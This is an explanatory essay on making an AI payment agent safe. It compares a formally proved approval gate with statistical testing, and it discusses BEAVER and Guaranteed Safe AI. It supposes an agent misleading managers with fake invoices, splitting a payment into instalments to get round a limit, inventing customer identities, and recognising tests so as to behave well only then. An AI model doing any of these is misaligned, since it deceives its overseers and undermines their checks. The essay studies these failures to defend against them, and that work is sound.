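The proof assumes several things that the gate's code can't guarantee:

- Every payment passes through the gate, so the agent has no other way to log in to the bank.
- Only a manager's approval can create a token.
- The program that is running is the one that the company verified.
- The bank sends the amount and uses the account that the gate specifies.

AgentProof, a tool covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reads the chart of steps that developers write for an agent and looks for paths that skip a required check. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. The tool takes less than a second on charts with up to 5,000 nodes. But it only works when developers fix the possible steps in advance, and most deployed agents choose their steps as they go.

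The gate also checks only that a manager approved the payment, not why. If the agent describes a fake supplier's invoice as "Acme's usual monthly bill" and the manager approves it, the token is valid and the gate correctly sends the money. To prove that this never happens, the company would need a formal definition of "misleading" and an accurate model of how managers read messages. It can reduce the problem by making the approval screen show the amount, recipient and account directly from the company's records, and it can prove that the screen does so. But the company has to test whether managers still approve payments they should refuse, because that depends on human behaviour.

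Both methods fail if the specification doesn't cover the harm. If the company applies the $1,000 limit to each payment instead of to the total on each invoice, an agent can pay a $5,000 invoice in ten instalments of $500 without any approval. The proof is still valid, and a test that uses the same rule will show no violations. Testing has a small advantage here because it records what the agent did, and a person who reads the records may notice the ten instalments.

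### The two methods side by side

| | Formal verification of the gate | Statistical testing of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every behaviour that the model of the gate allows | The test distribution, based on a sample of runs |
| What it assumes | The model matches the running system, and nothing bypasses the gate | Runs are independent, deployment resembles the test, and the monitor is accurate |
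| What a pass means | The modelled gate never breaks the rule | Violations are rare, at a stated confidence |
| What a fail means | The model allows a violation, which may be impossible in the real system, or the tool found no proof | The agent broke the rule too often, or there were too few runs to show that it is safe |
| Main cost | Expert work, which grows with the size and complexity of the program | Runs, whose number grows as the threshold falls |
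| When to repeat it | When the gate or its surroundings change | When the agent or its tasks change |
| How it goes wrong | An assumption is false, such as when the agent has a second bank login | The sample is unlucky or unrepresentative, or the agent recognises the test |
| Failure they share | The specification misses the harm | The specification misses the harm |

When the company gives the agent a new language model or a new set of instructions, it has to test the agent again. The proof still holds after such an update because it already covers anything the agent might do.

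### Blocking violations doesn't complete the task

A proof of safety doesn't show that an agent is useful, because a gate that refuses every payment never breaks the rule. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's work changes when a checker can block its actions. They used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with two small open-weight models. In some runs the agent acted freely. In others, the same language model also reviewed each proposed action, and the agent could revise rejected actions.

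The table shows how many tasks the agents completed, and how many they completed without breaking any safety rule. The checker in these runs had a copy of the rules:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
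| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Yet in 11 of the study's 12 settings, including those with no checker, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely, and in the other they completed 5.3% safely.

Safe completion was about as low without the checker as with it, and in one setting it was higher with the checker. The table therefore doesn't support *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which treats this result as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The experiment shows that a checker did little to help agents that almost never worked safely without one. The "tax" in the study's title refers to token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high in the versions with a checker.

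The 94.1% also needs careful interpretation, because nearly every completed task in that setting included a violation. The checker must have let at least one through each time. The software did execute an action anyway after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs across the whole study. Unlike a proved gate, a language model acting as a checker can miss violations.

Many of the violations involved invented identities. In one case, a customer refused to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that didn't come from earlier records. Similarly, the payment gate should accept a token only if the approval system signed it, and never rely on the agent's report that a manager approved.

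Enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which restricts the language model as it writes a tool call so that it can produce only calls that obey the rules. The agent receives a permitted alternative instead of a refusal. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The survey nevertheless found no approach with all five properties that it considers necessary:

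- soundness, which means that whatever the method proves is true
- completeness, which means that it can prove everything that is true
- the ability to handle long tasks
- rules that mean what people intended
- an agent that remains useful

Monitors that check actions during a run suit real agents but look only one or a few steps ahead. Checks before a run can cover every path through a workflow, but only if developers have fixed the workflow in advance. The evidence on all these methods is limited. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main findings, including the one about the verifier tax, because they rest on one or two studies of narrow tasks.

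### Guaranteed limits on a language model's output

A proof about the gate assumes that the language model could write anything. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that analyses the model itself and calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the model's response to one prompt satisfies a constraint.

BEAVER uses the model's probabilities for each next token to build a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A separate program checks each complete response against the constraint. The total probability of the responses that pass is the lower limit on the probability that the model satisfies the constraint. Adding the probability of the unresolved responses gives the upper limit.

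Suppose the payment agent is waiting for its manager and must choose its next command. The language model gives a 90% probability to "ask again", 6% to "wait" and 1% to "pay now". The other 3% belongs to longer commands that the program hasn't explored yet. The chance that the agent breaks the rule with this command is therefore at least 1% and at most 4%. Exploring the longer commands would narrow this range, but the limits are valid at every stage. The earlier method that built a Markov chain from a model's tokens gave only a lower limit.

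Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the response had more than a 10% chance of breaking the constraint. BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same computing budget on a test of toxic language, and 1.2 times as many on a test of insecure code.

That sampling method also gave guaranteed limits, by adding up the probabilities of the different responses it had drawn. An ordinary statistical test accepts a small chance of error and can support a low limit much more easily. For one prompt, 29 clean responses are enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is at most 10%, and 299 are enough for 1%. On the toxicity test, BEAVER's upper and lower limits were about 22 to 39 percentage points apart on average, depending on the model. That gap is far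 too wide to show that the chance of a violation is below 1% on a typical prompt.

BEAVER's guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. To describe a whole distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random for each task, classified each one, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval. In a test of whether models leak email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for every model. This estimate for the whole distribution is statistical, even though the limits for each prompt are certain.

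### How far this reaches towards agents

The responses in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and longer ones quickly become too improbable to explore individually. If the most likely token has a 90% probability at every step, then after 66 tokens even the most likely text has a probability below 0.1%, the level at which BEAVER stopped exploring in the toxicity and code tests. An agent's run is far longer and, as with the Markov chains built from tokens, the language model supplies no probabilities for other people's replies. The method also needs the language model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that they reach only through a company's service.

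Combining sampling with exact bounds could extend what can be checked. Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning, then used BEAVER to calculate bounds on the probability of a bad answer. Among the cases where the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, 22% for one model and 49% for the other still had more than a 10% chance of ending in an insecure answer, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

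The developer of the payment agent could similarly sample runs up to a moment when the agent is waiting for approval, and calculate limits on the probability that the next command is a payment. Each run would give a range for that probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. But the developer would still need enough runs to represent the situations that the agent meets, and the result would cover only the next command.

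### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems in general. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the AI satisfies the specification in that world model and produces evidence that others can check. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

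Advocates of formal verification argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence when the stakes are high. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying model for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers can search for inputs that the testers missed, and deployment conditions change over time. The advocates suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The rule of three supports a weaker upper limit of three per million miles at 95% confidence. Both figures could become wrong if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars.

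Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. This doesn't weaken the proved gate, because an agent that behaves perfectly in tests and then tries to steal money still can't send a large payment through the gate without a token.

The argument for proof is strongest when even very rare violations are unacceptable. According to the 1993 papers on critical software, testing can't support such requirements. The gate's proof takes the same amount of work whether the company will accept one violation in 100 runs or none at all.

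Dalrymple and colleagues cite a precedent from engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. For software, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems. In a US defence research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

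### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics accept these successes with software but doubt that they extend to the physical and social world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain errors but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. If verification had removed all of that risk, the failure rate would have fallen only from about 50% to 40%.

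Dickson argues that biology and society are harder still. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person, researchers would have to simulate years in the life of a human body with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A chatbot's reply could end up in a speech, an email or a social media post, so nobody knows in advance whose mind to model. Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection, that a world model doesn't remove the problem because somebody must still show that it matches reality. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

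*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be useful without being precise. It only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. For example, researchers might not need to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. They could try to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

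The payment gate already works this way. In its model, the agent can call the tool and the manager can approve at any time, so the model needs no theory of how either behaves. This approach fails when the rule is about persuasion, because if the company assumes that any message might mislead any manager, it can prove an agent safe only if the agent sends managers no messages.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The article itself concedes much of this point, describing the approach as less suitable for problems that depend on the actions of individual people and unpromising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. It recommends applying the approach to power grids and supply chains instead. The critics are therefore right about the approver, but their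 objections don't weaken the proof about the gate.

### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification has traditionally required so much expert work that few organisations have used it on large systems. AI can now do much of this work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that DafnyPro, a 2026 system that uses a language model, produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a standard benchmark, up from the previous best of 70%. These success rates don't show how much AI has reduced the work of verifying a large working system.

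The company doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-tested proof checker confirms every step. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, argues that this check is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. A program can pass a test by handling only the cases tested, while a proof must cover every possible case.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has changed its plans because of this progress. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in the real world behind verified "gatekeepers". In 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to train specialised AI systems for this, because it expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity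 the programme's main focus.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the new focus does suit verification, because a program can be described much more accurately than a power grid. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Proofs still need a world model, even if they become easier to produce. A proof checker can confirm that the gate's table contains no path to a second payment, but the company must investigate to learn whether somebody gave the agent another bank login, or whether managers read requests before they approve them. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

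AI can also help build the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes assistants that suggest parts of the model and look for surprising cases it leaves out. It advises against automating the job completely, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could build its errors into the model, and even a perfect proof would then rest on an inaccurate description of the world.

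### Proving the gate and testing the rest

For the payment agent, a proof is much better evidence that the gate's logic is correct than the past success of similar programs. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns the gate's surroundings, so testing is best used to check what the proof assumes and what it doesn't cover.

Testing whether the running gate matches the verified one takes little compute, because the tests don't need a language model. A program can send the gate requests with missing tokens, used tokens or wrong amounts, as well as simultaneous requests. At one millisecond per request, 3 million requests take 50 minutes. If the gate handles all of them correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the gate makes a mistake on at most one in a million requests generated the same way. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so this figure doesn't limit their chance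 of success.

Random tests are a poor way to find a hidden route around the gate. The company should instead list every account and program that can move money, and remove the agent's access to all of them except the payment tool.

Testing whether the agent misleads managers takes more effort. Suppose a well-informed manager would refuse 1% of invoices, such as those from fake suppliers. The company mixes 299 such invoices into the agent's work, without telling the managers which ones they are, and holds the payments so that no money leaves. If the managers refuse all 299, the company can be 95% confident that they approve at most 1% of such invoices, so bad invoices would be paid in at most 0.01% of all runs. Supporting the same limit with randomly chosen invoices would take about 100 times as many runs.

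This shortcut works only if the planted invoices resemble the real ones and the 1% estimate is right. If 3% of real invoices are bad, the limit rises to 0.03%. The company should also count the legitimate invoices that get paid, in case the managers are refusing everything.

After release, a separate program can compare the bank's payments with the approval system's tokens every day. If it finds a large payment without a token, one of the proof's assumptions is false, and the company should stop all payments until it knows which one. But the company expects managers to be misled in a few cases, so it can add each case to the e-process that tracks how often this happens, and stop the agent if it becomes too common.
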